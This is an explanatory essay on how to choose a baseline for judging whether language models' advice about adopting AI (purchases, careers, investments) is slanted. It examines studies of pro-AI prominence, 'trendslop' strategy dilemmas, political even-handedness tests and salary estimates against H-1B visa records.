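# Choosing a neutral baseline for judging whether advice about adopting AI is slanted

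## What makes advice about AI slanted

Advice about adopting artificial intelligence (AI) concerns whether to buy an AI tool, automate a task, train for an AI job or invest in an AI company. People increasingly take these decisions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so the adviser is often a product of the AI industry. Researchers have begun to check whether the advice favours AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked eleven models for top-five lists of investments, courses of study, careers and startup ideas, and AI appeared in about three-quarters of the lists. Because no authoritative list specifies how often AI should appear, they called this result prominence rather than bias. Prominence describes how often and how high AI options appear, without any claim about how often they should.

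Objecting to how prominently AI features in advice requires a claim about how prominent it should be. Advice is slanted when it differs from a stated baseline systematically and in one direction. The baseline is the standard of unslanted advice against which the model's recommendations are compared. The candidates are an even split between AI and other options, AI's share of the market, official records, the returns on purchases that firms made, the failure rate of earlier technology projects, the verdicts of an expert panel (qualified people who judge the same cases independently of the model), and the model's own answers when the prompt names a different technology.

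Under that definition, errors count as slant only if they are systematic. A model that recommends one purchase too strongly and the next too weakly, with no pattern to its errors, is unreliable but not slanted. A model can also be slanted against AI, if it regularly advises firms against tools that would have paid for themselves. Nothing in the definition implies that this is less likely than a slant in favor of AI.

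### A departure from what?

The definition adapts one from Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton University, who argues in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) that bias, in the sense people object to, is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates the idea with a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court that convicts an innocent person because of one piece of faulty evidence has made a mistake, but a judge who presumes that defendants of one race are probably guilty is biased, because that presumption leads to systematic departures from the standard.

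On this account, anyone who calls a model's advice slanted is always making two claims. The first is that the model recommends AI more often, or less often, than the baseline would. The second is that good advice would match the baseline. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, and a defender of the model can dispute either. The defender may say that the difference is noise, that the analyst has misapplied a good standard, or that the standard shouldn't be used to judge advice at all.

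*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" for any deviation from a standard and points out that the same thing can deviate from one standard while satisfying another. It cites figures showing that women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, but whether either difference is unjust depends on a moral standard that the percentages do not contain. Market share has the same limitation as a baseline for advice. If 22% of firms have adopted AI, that number describes what firms did, which reflects their budgets, caution and mistakes. Showing that an adviser should aim for it takes a further argument.

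Whether advice is slanted also depends on the population used as the baseline. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car that has learned only from Pittsburgh traffic. It may show no bias compared with how people drive in Pittsburgh, but it is biased compared with how people drive across the United States. Similarly, advice that suits software companies could be slanted if given unchanged to dental practices.

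*Apolitical Intelligence* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied two standards of neutrality to Delphi, a model that learned moral judgements from crowdsourced data, using contested American political questions. The first was calibration, which required Delphi to be less certain where the public is more divided. The second was nonpartisanship, which required its answers to be closer to the views of the public as a whole than to those of any party. Delphi failed both, as its uncertainty had no link to public division and its answers were closer to Democrats' views than to the overall average. A model could pass the first test and fail the second by being unsure on the divisive questions but leaning toward the same party on each, so whether a model counts as neutral can depend on the standard used.

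Kelly's account also explains why these arguments tend to go in circles. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2024), he discusses the familiar exchange in which one person accuses another of bias and is told that only a biased person would say so. Suppose a model recommends an AI tool to 70 firms out of 100. An enthusiast who thinks 90 of them should buy it will find the recommendations too cautious, and a sceptic who thinks only 20 should will find them too pushy. By their own standards, each has grounds for thinking that the other's baseline is slanted. Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024), a survey of philosophical theories of bias, explains why introspection does not help. People check their judgements against their own norms, find that the two agree, and conclude that they are unbiased. An analyst who chooses a baseline because it "looks about right" is doing the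 same. Writing down the baseline and the reasons for it before counting any answers is at least a partial safeguard.

Philosophers disagree about whether "bias" is always a criticism. Johnson defends a functional account, on which a bias is whatever lets a mind or a machine reach one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Such biases are often useful. Human vision, for instance, relies on the assumption that light comes from above, and could not recover depth from a flat retinal image without some such assumption. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many standard cases of bias are not best understood as responses to inconclusive evidence. Berker objects in *Comments on Kelly* (2025) that Kelly should not have posited a non-pejorative sense of the word at all. Much of this dispute does not have to be settled to judge advice about AI. An adviser with incomplete evidence must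 rely on some prior assumption, so leaning one way is not in itself a fault. "Slant" here means only the direction and size of that lean against a named baseline, and it becomes a criticism once someone has defended the baseline.

Slant is also a property of a model's answers, and is little evidence of how the model arrived at them. The Public Discourse review gives the example of a pollster who interviews only the residents of one small Californian city, which happens to mirror the whole country, so the result is fine despite the bad method. A model might likewise reach sensible recommendations by a method nobody would endorse, or slanted ones by a defensible method.

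### When a probable failure is worth trying

Any baseline built on payoffs needs a rule for turning chances of success into advice. Take the simplest case. A project costs *C*. It returns *B* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and it succeeds with probability *p*. Its average return is *p* × *B*, so its average gain after costs is

*p* × *B* − *C*.

That quantity is positive exactly when the chance of success, *p*, is greater than *C*/*B*. This ratio is the break-even probability, above which the project is worth its cost.

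If a project costs 100 and returns 400 on success, its break-even probability is 100/400, or 25%. Suppose the real chance of success is 30%. The project will probably fail, but its average gain is still 0.3 × 400 − 100 = 20. A company that tried ten such projects would spend 1,000, could expect about three successes, and would collect 1,200 from them. So "this will probably fail" and "you should try it" can both be true, and a high failure rate does not by itself show that an adviser who recommended the project gave slanted advice. Conversely, if success returned only 150, the break-even probability would be about 67%, and a project with a 60% chance of working would lose money on average.

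The assumption that a failed project returns nothing often needs adjusting. If failure leaves something worth *S*, the threshold becomes (*C* − *S*)/(*B* − *S*). Reusable equipment and training worth 40 would lower it from 25% to about 17%. If failure instead did a further 100 of damage, such as lost records and disrupted work, *S* would be −100 and the threshold would rise to 40%. The threshold also depends on the alternatives. If the same 100 could earn a net gain of 60 elsewhere, the AI project would have to beat that gain, and the threshold would again be 40%.

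The rule also makes a value judgement by treating the average result as what matters. That is reasonable for a large company making many small bets, but much less so for a shop that can afford one attempt and would close if it failed. Two careful advisers could agree on every number and still give the shop different advice.

### Three things people call bias

The formula helps separate three complaints that share a name. Each concerns a different fault, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

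An adviser can get the payoff wrong. If the project that costs 100 and returns 400 has a true 20% chance of success, it loses 20 on average. A model that estimates the chance at 30% calculates an average gain of 20 and recommends the purchase. Overestimating *B* or leaving part of the cost out of *C* can have the same effect. But a wrong estimate does not always produce wrong advice. If the true chance were 50% and the model estimated 60%, the recommendation would be to buy at either figure. Errors matter most near the threshold, which is one reason why measuring a model's estimates differs from measuring its recommendations.

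In *Bias*, Kelly treats systematic inaccuracy as a departure from a norm of truth. A critical review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that the genuine norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence. People who once believed, on the evidence they had, that the sun circles the earth were wrong but not biased. A model that had learned mostly from vendors' success stories might be in a similar position, with estimates that fit the evidence it learned from but are too optimistic. The reviewer's distinction affects how the problem is diagnosed and corrected, but it does not reduce the loss of a firm that followed the advice. The advice would be slanted on either view when measured against recorded outcomes.

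A second complaint is that the adviser gives weight to goals the user does not share. This can happen even when every estimate is correct. Suppose a model puts a purchase's chance of success at 20% and calculates that spending 100 will return 80 on average, but recommends it anyway because it treats being early with a new technology as worth another 40. That may be excellent advice for a firm that wants to be early, but it is bad advice for a clinic that only wants fewer missed appointments, and a record of payoffs would not reveal the fault. Trabelsi and colleagues describe an earlier study that found stable value preferences in models' everyday advice, including a tendency to put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection. That finding does not concern AI purchases, though such a weighting could plausibly tilt advice about them.

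The right weighting depends on the adviser's role. The Public Discourse review describes a hypothetical parent at a public pool who can save only one of two drowning children and rescues a stranger's child instead of her own, reasoning impartially that the stranger's child has better prospects. Most people would find that callous in a parent, though they would expect a lifeguard to show impartial concern for every swimmer. An adviser to one person is more like the parent, so someone deciding whether to retrain for an AI job needs advice that gives more weight to their own debts, health and tastes than to the economy's demand for engineers.

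The third complaint is about the word "AI" itself. Two prompts might describe the same product, price, evidence and buyer, but one calls the product an AI scheduling tool and the other calls it scheduling software. If the model recommends only the "AI" version, it violates what Kelly calls the symmetry norm, roughly that one should treat like cases alike. Trabelsi and colleagues found a similar effect in salary estimates, where replacing a job's title with a matched AI-related one, with every other supplied detail unchanged, raised the predicted pay by about 10%.

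As the critical review of *Bias* insists, the requirement is to treat relevantly similar cases in relevantly similar ways. Two cases that differ only in the label "AI" may not be relevantly similar, because the label can carry information. If AI tools succeed more or less often than ordinary software, an adviser who hears "AI" should adjust the advice. In the matched job records that Trabelsi and colleagues used, the AI-titled jobs paid just under 3% more. Part of the 10% was therefore a response to a real difference, and only the excess supports a charge of slant.

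An example in the same review helps separate slant towards AI from general optimism. A basketball referee always penalises the attacking player for a certain collision when the defender is at fault. He makes this mistake equally often for both teams, so the reviewer finds it odd to call him biased, even though his errors follow a pattern. Similarly, suppose a model adds ten points to the chance of success of every project described to it, with AI or without. It is too optimistic when checked against the records of AI projects, but it shows no preference for AI when its treatment of other technologies is used as the baseline. A firm reading a headline about "pro-AI bias" would want to know which comparison the headline was based on.

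### One set of answers, six baselines

The following example, whose numbers are all invented, shows how much the choice of baseline can change whether advice is judged slanted. A model advises 100 firms on whether to buy an AI tool and tells 70 of them to buy it.

| Baseline | "Buy" answers expected | The model's 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Even split between buying and not buying | 50 | 20 too many |
| Adoption rate of 22% among similar firms | 22 | 48 too many |
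| Expert panel judging the same cases | 60 | 10 too many |
| Purchases that paid off | 75 | 5 too few |
| Success rate of 30% in past projects, with a 25% threshold in every case | 100 | 30 too few |
| Same prompts with "AI" replaced | 66 | 4 too many |

The advice is identical in every row, but the verdict ranges from 48 too many to 30 too few, and on two of the six baselines the model is slanted against AI. How enthusiastic the model should have been is open to dispute because AI's value is also disputed. Trabelsi and colleagues grant that AI jobs may actually pay more and that AI degree programmes may be growing. A firm buying an AI tool today also has to guess how well the tool will work for it, since nobody has observed that yet.

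In the row with the 30% success rate, the baseline is "buy" in all 100 cases because each firm has a 30% chance of success and needs only 25% to break even. Around 70 of the purchases would still fail if the past rate held. This baseline is sensitive to the threshold. If every firm needed a 35% chance, the expected number of "buy" answers would drop from 100 to zero, and the same advice would go from 30 too few "buy" answers to 70 too many. If thresholds differed from firm to firm, the expected number would fall somewhere between. The 30% comes from earlier projects, so it doesn't contradict the 75 purchases that paid off when all 100 of these firms went ahead. The gap between the two figures does show how badly past projects can predict new ones, in either direction.

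A gap of four, as in the last row, may not be slant. Suppose that replacing "AI" changed four answers, all from "buy" to "don't buy". If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight. A paraphrase control, which rewords the prompts without changing their meaning, would show how many answers change for no relevant reason.

Totals can also hide disagreements about individual firms. The model advised 70 firms to buy and the panel advised 60, so the slant is 10 however much the two lists overlap. If the model's 70 included all of the panel's 60, they disagreed about only 10 firms. If the lists had only 30 firms in common, the smallest possible overlap, then the model advised 40 firms to buy that the panel did not, and the panel advised 30 that the model did not, for a total of 70 disagreements.

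Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, offers a measure of something a total leaves out, which is how much a model's answers depend on the case. He compares the probabilities of the possible answers given a particular input with their probabilities when the input is ignored, and defines bias as the inverse of the divergence between the two. The less the answer depends on the case, the larger the bias, and if it does not depend on the case at all, the divergence is zero and the bias is infinite. Resnik does not treat bias in this sense as bad in itself, and he too needs a norm to say when it does harm. By this measure, a model that recommends buying with a probability of 70%, whatever a firm has said about itself, is infinitely biased. Its expected total is only 5 below the 75 purchases that paid off. But on average it would advise 22 or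 23 of the firms that stood to gain not to buy, and 17 or 18 of the others to buy at a loss, for about 40 wrong answers in 100.

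## Counting how often models recommend AI

The most direct way to look for slant is to ask models for recommendations and count how many involve AI. Trabelsi and colleagues drew their top-five lists from 100 short prompts. The prompts cover five questions in each of the four domains, such as "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?", with five wordings of each question. The models aren't given options to choose from. A program searches each ranked list for a fixed set of terms, including "machine learning", "neural networks", "prompt engineering" and any compound beginning with "AI".

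The team has released two versions of the experiment. The first, from January 2026, covers 17 models, four proprietary (available only through their developers) and 13 open-weight (free for anyone to download and run). The revised version covers 11 models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the share of lists that contained AI, with AI's mean rank in those lists in brackets.

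| Domain | January, proprietary | January, open-weight | Revised, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 99% (1.02) | 96% (1.51) | 99% (1.07) |
| Startups | 100% (1.00) | 93% (1.47) | 99% (1.02) |
| Careers | 84% (1.31) | 60% (2.13) | 61% (1.74) |
| Investment | 70% (1.54) | 52% (2.06) | 41% (1.32) |
| All | 88% (1.22) | 75% (1.79) | 75% (1.23) |

In the revised version, AI appeared in 827 of 1,100 lists (75.18%). When models included AI, they usually put it first, at a mean rank of 1.23.

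In January, proprietary models recommended AI more often than open-weight ones by 13 percentage points. The team suggested that training on users' ratings might reward AI as a safe, modern-sounding answer. The gap is about 4 points in the revised figures, which average 78% across the four proprietary models and 74% across the seven open-weight ones. In the January version, Grok 4.1 Fast included AI in about 97% of its lists, more than any other proprietary model, while Grok 4.3 did so in 65% in the revised version. Few models appear in both versions of the study, so the gap may have shrunk because developers changed something or because the first selection was unusual.

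### Why the revised version has no test

In January the team compared AI's mean rank with 3.0, the middle of a five-item list, and found that every model ranked AI significantly higher. They dropped this test from the revised version because they had no defensible reference value. They now use nearly the same counts they described as a bias in January to claim only that AI is prominent.

The change was right. AI would have a mean rank of 3.0 if a model put one AI item on each list and ordered the list at random, but a sensible adviser orders a top five deliberately. Judged against 3.0, an accurate list of the world's largest countries would show a bias towards Russia, because Russia comes first. Lists with several AI items raise a further problem, because the revised version scores a list by its highest AI item. If *k* of the five items mention AI and their order is random, the highest one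 has an average rank of 6/(*k* + 1), which is 3 for one item, 2 for two and 1.5 for three. A model asked for five software ideas can easily include AI in all of them, and its AI rank is then 1 in any order.

There is also no natural baseline for how often a model's lists include AI. If a model picked five fields at random from 14, AI would appear in 36% of lists, but if it picked from 50, AI would appear in only 10%. The prompts leave the options open, so an analyst calculating a chance level would have to choose the number of options, and that choice would largely determine whether the advice looked slanted.

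In January the team also argued that proprietary models recommended AI so consistently that they must be following a rigid default instead of weighing the options. The setup weakens that argument because the models used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next word at each step instead of sampling from the alternatives. If a model gives AI a 40% chance of heading the list and every rival field a smaller chance, AI heads the list every time under greedy decoding. The experiment shows which answer a model finds most probable, but it can make an answer that is only slightly more probable than the others look certain.

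The January version also contrasted the 70% inclusion rate for investments with the International Monetary Fund's caution about AI and with warnings of a bubble. Those are real disagreements about AI's value, but they can't be compared directly with the inclusion rate, because an economist might think AI shares are overpriced and still name AI among the five leading investment themes. To compare the two, someone would have to give the economists the same prompts.

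### What the prompts ask for

All 100 prompts are requests for the current "top", "best", "leading", "strongest" or "most promising" options. Even the question about long-term investments is about which are best "right now". This wording favours whatever is growing and in the news, so it may itself raise the count of AI recommendations. No prompt is about what to avoid, and none includes details about the person asking, such as savings, skills or tolerance for risk.

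The revised version contains some evidence that wording matters. The team recalculated the inclusion rate five times, leaving out a different one of the five wordings each time, and got results between 72.05% and 76.70%. This range is narrow because each result averages over the four remaining wordings. The results imply that AI appeared in about 88% of lists for one wording (5 × 75.18 − 4 × 72.05 = 87.7) and about 69% for another. That gap of nearly 20 points between near-synonyms is large compared with many of the differences between models.

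Changing the form of the question might matter more. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a test of 4,442 groups of opinion questions that have many valid answers, though models tend to settle on one. When asked directly, four models favored one answer in 36% to 78% of the groups. Only about a quarter of these preferences persisted when the question came in a different form. The paper calls those preferences deep and the rest shallow. Trabelsi and colleagues' paraphrases all keep the same form, so they can't show whether the preference for AI is deep or shallow. Asking for the five most overrated fields would be one way to find out.

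The January version of Trabelsi and colleagues' paper hints at what such a question might produce. The team measured how close the internal representation of "Artificial Intelligence" was to those of generic phrases about academic disciplines in 12 open-weight models. On average, AI was closer than any of 13 other fields to positive phrases, such as "The leading academic discipline", and also to neutral phrases and negative ones, such as "The most disappointing academic discipline". The researchers tentatively suggest that AI serves as a default example of a field, whether the context is praise or blame, though they caution that this kind of similarity is not a calibrated measure of meaning. If they are right, AI is prominent partly because it is a default example, and a high count would be weaker evidence that the models favour it.

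The low figure for investments may also reflect the choice of questions. Two of the five investment questions ask for sectors and themes, where AI is an obvious candidate. Two others ask for asset classes and portfolio strategies, where the usual answers are things like bonds or index funds. If AI had appeared in every list of sectors and themes and in no other investment list, the rate would have been 40%, close to the 41% that the team found. So the models may be no less likely to recommend AI as an investment than as a field of study when the question invites it. The startup questions can inflate the rate, because almost any product can be "AI-powered", and the program counts a scheduling app with that label as a recommendation of AI.

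### Augmenting or automating

*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, reports a different kind of count, in which models had to choose between two options in each of seven business dilemmas. These included long-term versus short-term performance, and differentiation (charging more for something distinctive) versus commoditization (competing on cost). The dilemma closest to AI adoption was between automation, which replaces workers with technology, and augmentation, which uses technology to extend what existing workers can do.

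The comparison covered ChatGPT, GPT-5 through its API, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. For each dilemma, the researchers plotted each system's average preference over 50 runs on a scale from 0% to 100% and treated the centre as neutral. On most dilemmas the systems clustered towards the same side, preferring augmentation to automation, differentiation to commoditization and the long term to the short term. They differed much only on the choice between exploring new markets and exploiting existing ones.

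GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models also took part in Trabelsi and colleagues' experiment, where they recommended AI freely. Yet the dilemma would make these models look slanted against AI if automation counted as the pro-AI answer. The two results are compatible because both options in the dilemma involve deploying technology. A firm that follows the advice to augment its workers may still buy an AI tool for every one of them. The dilemma measures which use of the technology the models recommend, but it can't measure how readily they recommend adoption because it has no option to buy nothing. A model can readily recommend that firms use AI while tending to advise against replacing workers with it.

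The 50% mark is hard to defend as a baseline. Suppose augmentation is the better choice for 60% of firms, and the prompt says nothing about the particular firm. An adviser who always answers "augment" is right 60% of the time. One who splits the answers evenly is right 50% of the time, and one who answers "augment" at random in 60% of cases is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The best policy is therefore to recommend augmentation every time, which gives a score of 100%, as far from 50% as possible. Repeating a dilemma 50 times doesn't help, because it yields 50 answers to one question rather than advice on 50 different firms.

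Romasanta and colleagues have better evidence from more than 15,000 trials with ChatGPT, in which they varied the industry and the amount of detail. The contexts included banks, hospitals, nonprofits, technology startups and a traditional construction company. Adding context changed the share of favoured answers by only 11% on average, sometimes up and sometimes down, and the general preferences remained. The criticism that advice changes too little from firm to firm resembles Resnik's complaint about answers that barely depend on the case. It doesn't rely on the 50% mark and requires only a reason to think that different firms should get different advice. The researchers give such a reason for pricing, since Walmart and Costco grew huge by keeping costs low. They give no comparable example of firms that did better by automating than by augmenting, so the criticism is weaker for that choice,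 which matters most here.

In another set of more than 15,000 ChatGPT trials, the researchers varied the prompt by reversing the order of the options, giving the model a managerial role, demanding an analysis of pros and cons, and promising a reward for success. On the augmentation and differentiation dilemmas, no change reduced the share of favoured answers by as much as 2%. On the other five dilemmas, the changes moved answers by about 22%. Most of that came from reversing the order of the options, which made the favoured answer 19% less likely.

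If that figure means percentage points, a model that chose the long term in 80% of runs with one order would choose it in 61% with the other. Averaging the two removes the effect of order and gives a preference of about 70%. Using only one order would overstate or understate the preference by nearly ten points. A preference that comes entirely from the order of the options is unreliability rather than slant, and asking every question in both orders removes it. The preference for augmentation hardly changed with the order, so order doesn't explain it.

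The researchers report that both of the study's 15,000-trial sets used only ChatGPT, although Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, describes seven models tested across 15,000 simulations. In the comparison of seven systems, each system answered seven dilemmas 50 times, for a total of about 2,450 answers. The finding that the preference for augmentation persists despite rewording and added context therefore concerns only one company's model.

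### Balance and abstention

The idea that a neutral adviser sits in the middle suits politics better, and AI companies have based tests on a version of it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair asks for help with the same topic from opposing political sides, and another model grades whether the two replies show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased from five political positions. Its graders look for five faults, including presenting opinions as the model's own and leaving out legitimate views.

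Anthropic and OpenAI both test whether the model serves people on each side equally well, and neither expects it to endorse each party half the time. That standard makes sense when people disagree largely about values and the choice belongs to the voter. Both companies also limit how far balance should go. Anthropic wants its model to offer several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and to be accurate on every topic. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for one side.

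A defender of balance could reply that there is no empirical consensus on AI's payoff. That is a good reason for a model to present the evidence on both sides when someone asks whether AI will transform their industry, but not to split its recommendations evenly. An even split is like deciding by coin toss, which forgoes half the average gain from good projects and accepts half the average loss from bad ones. The project in the earlier example costs 100 and returns 400 if it succeeds. With a 75% chance of success, it gains 200 on average, and a firm that decides by coin toss can expect only 100. With a 10% chance, the project loses 60 on average, and the coin toss costs the firm 30.

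Testers could adapt the political method to a narrower purpose. They could ask a model for the strongest case for buying a particular tool and, separately, the strongest case against it, then compare the depth and evidence of the two replies. This would catch a model that argues well for AI and poorly against it, but not one that argues both sides equally well and still advises every firm to buy.

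Anthropic and OpenAI both treat refusals as a possible fault, even though a model that recommends nothing can't recommend AI too often. OpenAI counts a refusal as bias when it lacks a valid justification. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests and Llama 4 refused 9%. Graders can also mistake a non-answer for fairness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5, as grader, sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one appeared helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request.

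Giving no recommendation about adopting AI usually favours whatever the person or firm is already doing. A firm that gets no recommendation will probably carry on without the tool, so a refusal works much like advice not to buy. For someone already enrolled on an AI course, a refusal works much like advice to continue.

The best argument for holding back a recommendation is that the adviser often lacks the facts needed to decide. Whether someone should retrain depends on their debts, so a model that asks about those first does its job better than one that answers at once. A count of recommendations does not record that behaviour. In Trabelsi and colleagues' revised experiment, all 1,100 replies contained five usable items, although none of the prompts said who was asking.

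Compromise has drawbacks too. When Romasanta and colleagues let ChatGPT answer without choosing a side, it often recommended both options at once. They call this the "hybrid trap", because a firm that pursues differentiation and low cost together needs conflicting abilities and can end up with neither advantage. A small trial of an AI tool is different, because spending 10 to find out whether a project costing 100 will work can be the best option available. The trial is valuable for the information it provides, not because it is halfway between buying and not buying.

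### Firms, markets and the public

A baseline based on how often people choose each option doesn't assume that all the options are equally good. For business purchases, the obvious candidate is the share of firms that already use AI, which the US Census Bureau tracks by survey. A reason to use it is that firms spend their own money and know things about their costs, staff and customers that outside analysts can't see. If a model recommends AI to firms far more often than similar firms choose it, the gap should be explained.

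But models could recommend AI more often than firms adopt it without being slanted. Firms that ask about an AI tool are probably likelier than average to have a use for it. Adoption also takes time, so while a useful technology is spreading, fewer firms use it than would benefit from it. If 22% of firms use AI today and 40% would gain from it, an adviser who recommended it to only 22% would overlook many firms that should adopt it. The current share can also be too high a baseline, when firms buy AI because their competitors did. And a firm that counts as an adopter may have automated a warehouse or may have one employee who drafts emails with a chatbot, so the share is little help in judging any particular purchase.

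Even converting a share into an expected count requires an assumption. If each slot in a five-item list independently had a 22% chance of containing AI, 71% of lists would contain it at least once. That is close to the 75% in the revised experiment, so the models would seem roughly neutral in how often they include AI. But the highest AI item in those lists would have an average rank of about 2.5, compared with the 1.23 that the team found, so the models would still seem to rank AI too high.

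For investment advice, the natural share is the fraction of a market index's total value that AI companies make up. This baseline has the strongest theoretical support of the three. Prices combine the judgements of many people with money at stake, and an investor with no special knowledge has good reason to hold companies in proportion to their market value. An adviser who urges a client to hold much more AI than that is claiming to know something that market prices don't reflect.

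The analyst still has to decide which companies count as AI companies. A chipmaker that sells mostly to AI data centres probably does, but a software firm that has added a chatbot to its products is a less clear case. An index weight also applies to amounts of money, which lists don't contain. If AI companies made up 30% of an index, a list of sectors ordered by size would put AI at or near the top every time, so an inclusion rate of 41% would be low by comparison. A portfolio that followed the index would still hold 70% in other things, so a client who reads "1. AI" and puts in all their savings has gone far beyond the index, even though the list matched it. An index weight is also of little use to someone choosing a degree, since a company can be worth a lot and employ few people.

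Ordinary people's answers are a third possible baseline. Researchers have already had the public judge models' answers for political slant. Harrison (2025) reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. Another method is to give people and models the same questions. Trabelsi and colleagues cite one such comparison, a survey-based study by Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa (2025), which found that models expressed more positive attitudes than humans towards artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people across most tasks.

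Giving the 100 prompts to a sample of the public would be cheap, and it would show whether the models exaggerate people's existing enthusiasm for AI or merely repeat it. The comparison would be more useful for careers and courses than for software purchases, because people know something about which work they would enjoy and can afford to train for, but most have never had to decide whether a clinic should automate its appointments. People's views of AI also come from much the same news coverage and online writing that the models were trained on. People who ask a chatbot what to study may later repeat its answer in a survey, and as more of them do so, the public's lists will become more like the models'.

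## Comparing models' estimates with official records

An analyst can check some of a model's answers about AI without deciding how often it should recommend AI. The analyst asks for a number that a public record contains, such as the salary for a particular job, and compares the model's estimate with the record. The signed error is

(estimate − recorded value) / recorded value × 100%,

which is positive when the estimate is too high and negative when it is too low. The analyst averages these errors over a set of AI cases, does the same for similar cases that don't involve AI, and subtracts the second average from the first.

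Suppose an AI job pays 120,000 and a comparable job pays 100,000. One model estimates 132,000 and 110,000, which is 10% too high for both jobs, so the difference between its errors is zero. A second model estimates 132,000 and 104,000, which is 10% too high for the AI job and 4% too high for the other, a difference of 6 percentage points. Someone who checked only AI jobs would think the two models equally slanted, but subtracting the errors shows that the first model overestimates pay for both jobs equally.

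However, it removes only optimism that is proportional to pay. A third model that added a flat 12,000 to every salary would overestimate pay by 10% for the AI job and 12% for the other, so it would seem slightly slanted against AI. Comparing jobs with similar recorded pay keeps this problem small.

### Salaries in visa applications

Trabelsi and colleagues used this method on applications that American employers file to hire foreign professionals on temporary H-1B visas. The revised version of their paper uses 2,004 full-time jobs from fiscal years 2023 to 2025, half with AI titles and half without. The jobs are sorted into groups with equal numbers of AI and non-AI jobs, and all jobs in a group share the same year, occupation code, state, industry and wage level (the government's grading of the job's seniority). Most groups contain one of each.

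A language model sorted the titles into AI and non-AI and set aside the ambiguous ones. A human expert independently judged 200 of the titles and agreed with the model on 190. Eleven models then estimated each job's yearly salary from its title, occupation, city, state, industry code, number of positions and year, but not its wage level.

The models' estimates were on average 11.03% too high for the AI jobs and 3.51% too high for the others. The adjusted difference was 7.52 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.24 to 8.81). The difference was in the same direction for all 11 models, ranging from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

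The result doesn't depend much on how the difference is calculated. Giving every group equal weight raises it to 8.51 points. Percentage errors can exaggerate optimism, because a salary can be overestimated by any percentage but underestimated by at most 100%. When the team instead used logarithms of the ratio between estimate and record, which treat overestimates and underestimates evenly, the models' estimates relative to the record were still 7.09% higher for AI jobs.

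In the January version, proprietary models overestimated AI salaries by 10.29 points more than other salaries, compared with 4.24 points for open-weight models. That large gap does not appear in the revised figures, which average about 7.0 points for the four proprietary models and 7.8 for the seven open-weight ones. Without DeepSeek, the open-weight average would be 6.0.

### What the prevailing wage leaves out

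The models estimated a "yearly salary", but the revised paper's appendix gives the recorded value as the "annual prevailing wage", which is not what the job pays. The Department of Labor's *Prevailing Wages* page defines the prevailing wage as the average wage of similarly employed workers in the same occupation and area. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prevailing Wage Requirements for H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3 Workers in Specialty Occupations*, an employer must promise the visa worker at least the prevailing wage, or the average wage it pays its own similar employees if that is higher.

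The Department of Labor's proposed rule *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026) explains that the figure comes mainly from a government survey of about 1.1 million workplaces covering more than 830 occupations. Because the survey has no data on differences in skill within an occupation, the department calculates four wage levels, at roughly the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of pay. When an employer asks the department for a determination, officials use the job's title, description and requirements to choose the occupation and then the level. After that, the title doesn't affect the wage.

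A machine learning engineer and a database engineer with the same occupation code, area and level get the same survey-based prevailing wage, even if the first earns 50% more. Trabelsi's team matched its jobs on occupation, state, level and year, which are nearly everything that determines the prevailing wage. If employers pay extra for AI skills, the matched records omit most of that premium, and a model whose estimates include it will look too optimistic.

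A hypothetical pair of matched jobs shows how large this effect could be. Both have a prevailing wage of 100,000, but the AI job pays 111,000 and the ordinary job pays 103,500. A model that predicted both salaries perfectly would get signed errors of 11% and 3.5%, almost exactly the averages in the study. Nobody has shown that real offers follow this pattern, but the published averages can't rule it out. The 3.5% average error for ordinary jobs also isn't good evidence of general optimism, because the law forbids employers to pay less than the prevailing wage.

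Matched records can still have different benchmark wages. A state contains many local areas with different wages, and the federal regulations in the eCFR let employers take the prevailing wage from other legitimate sources instead of the government survey. A private survey might well have a separate figure for AI engineers. The AI-titled records had benchmark wages almost 3% higher than their matches, as mentioned earlier. But if these benchmarks are prevailing wages, that gap may reflect where in the state the jobs were, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much more AI jobs pay.

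The employer's proposed wage would be a better benchmark, and it is in the same files. The Department of Labor's *H 1B FY19 Record Layout*, which defines the columns for the 2019 files, lists it next to the prevailing wage. The later files also have it, since the team kept only applications that state a single proposed wage and dropped those that give a range. That rule would be odd if the scoring didn't use the proposed wage, so the appendix may misname the outcome, and the models may have been scored against proposed wages. If so, most of the objection disappears. The January version refers to the "ground-truth wage" and "actual salaries" without specifying the column, so it doesn't settle which wage was used.

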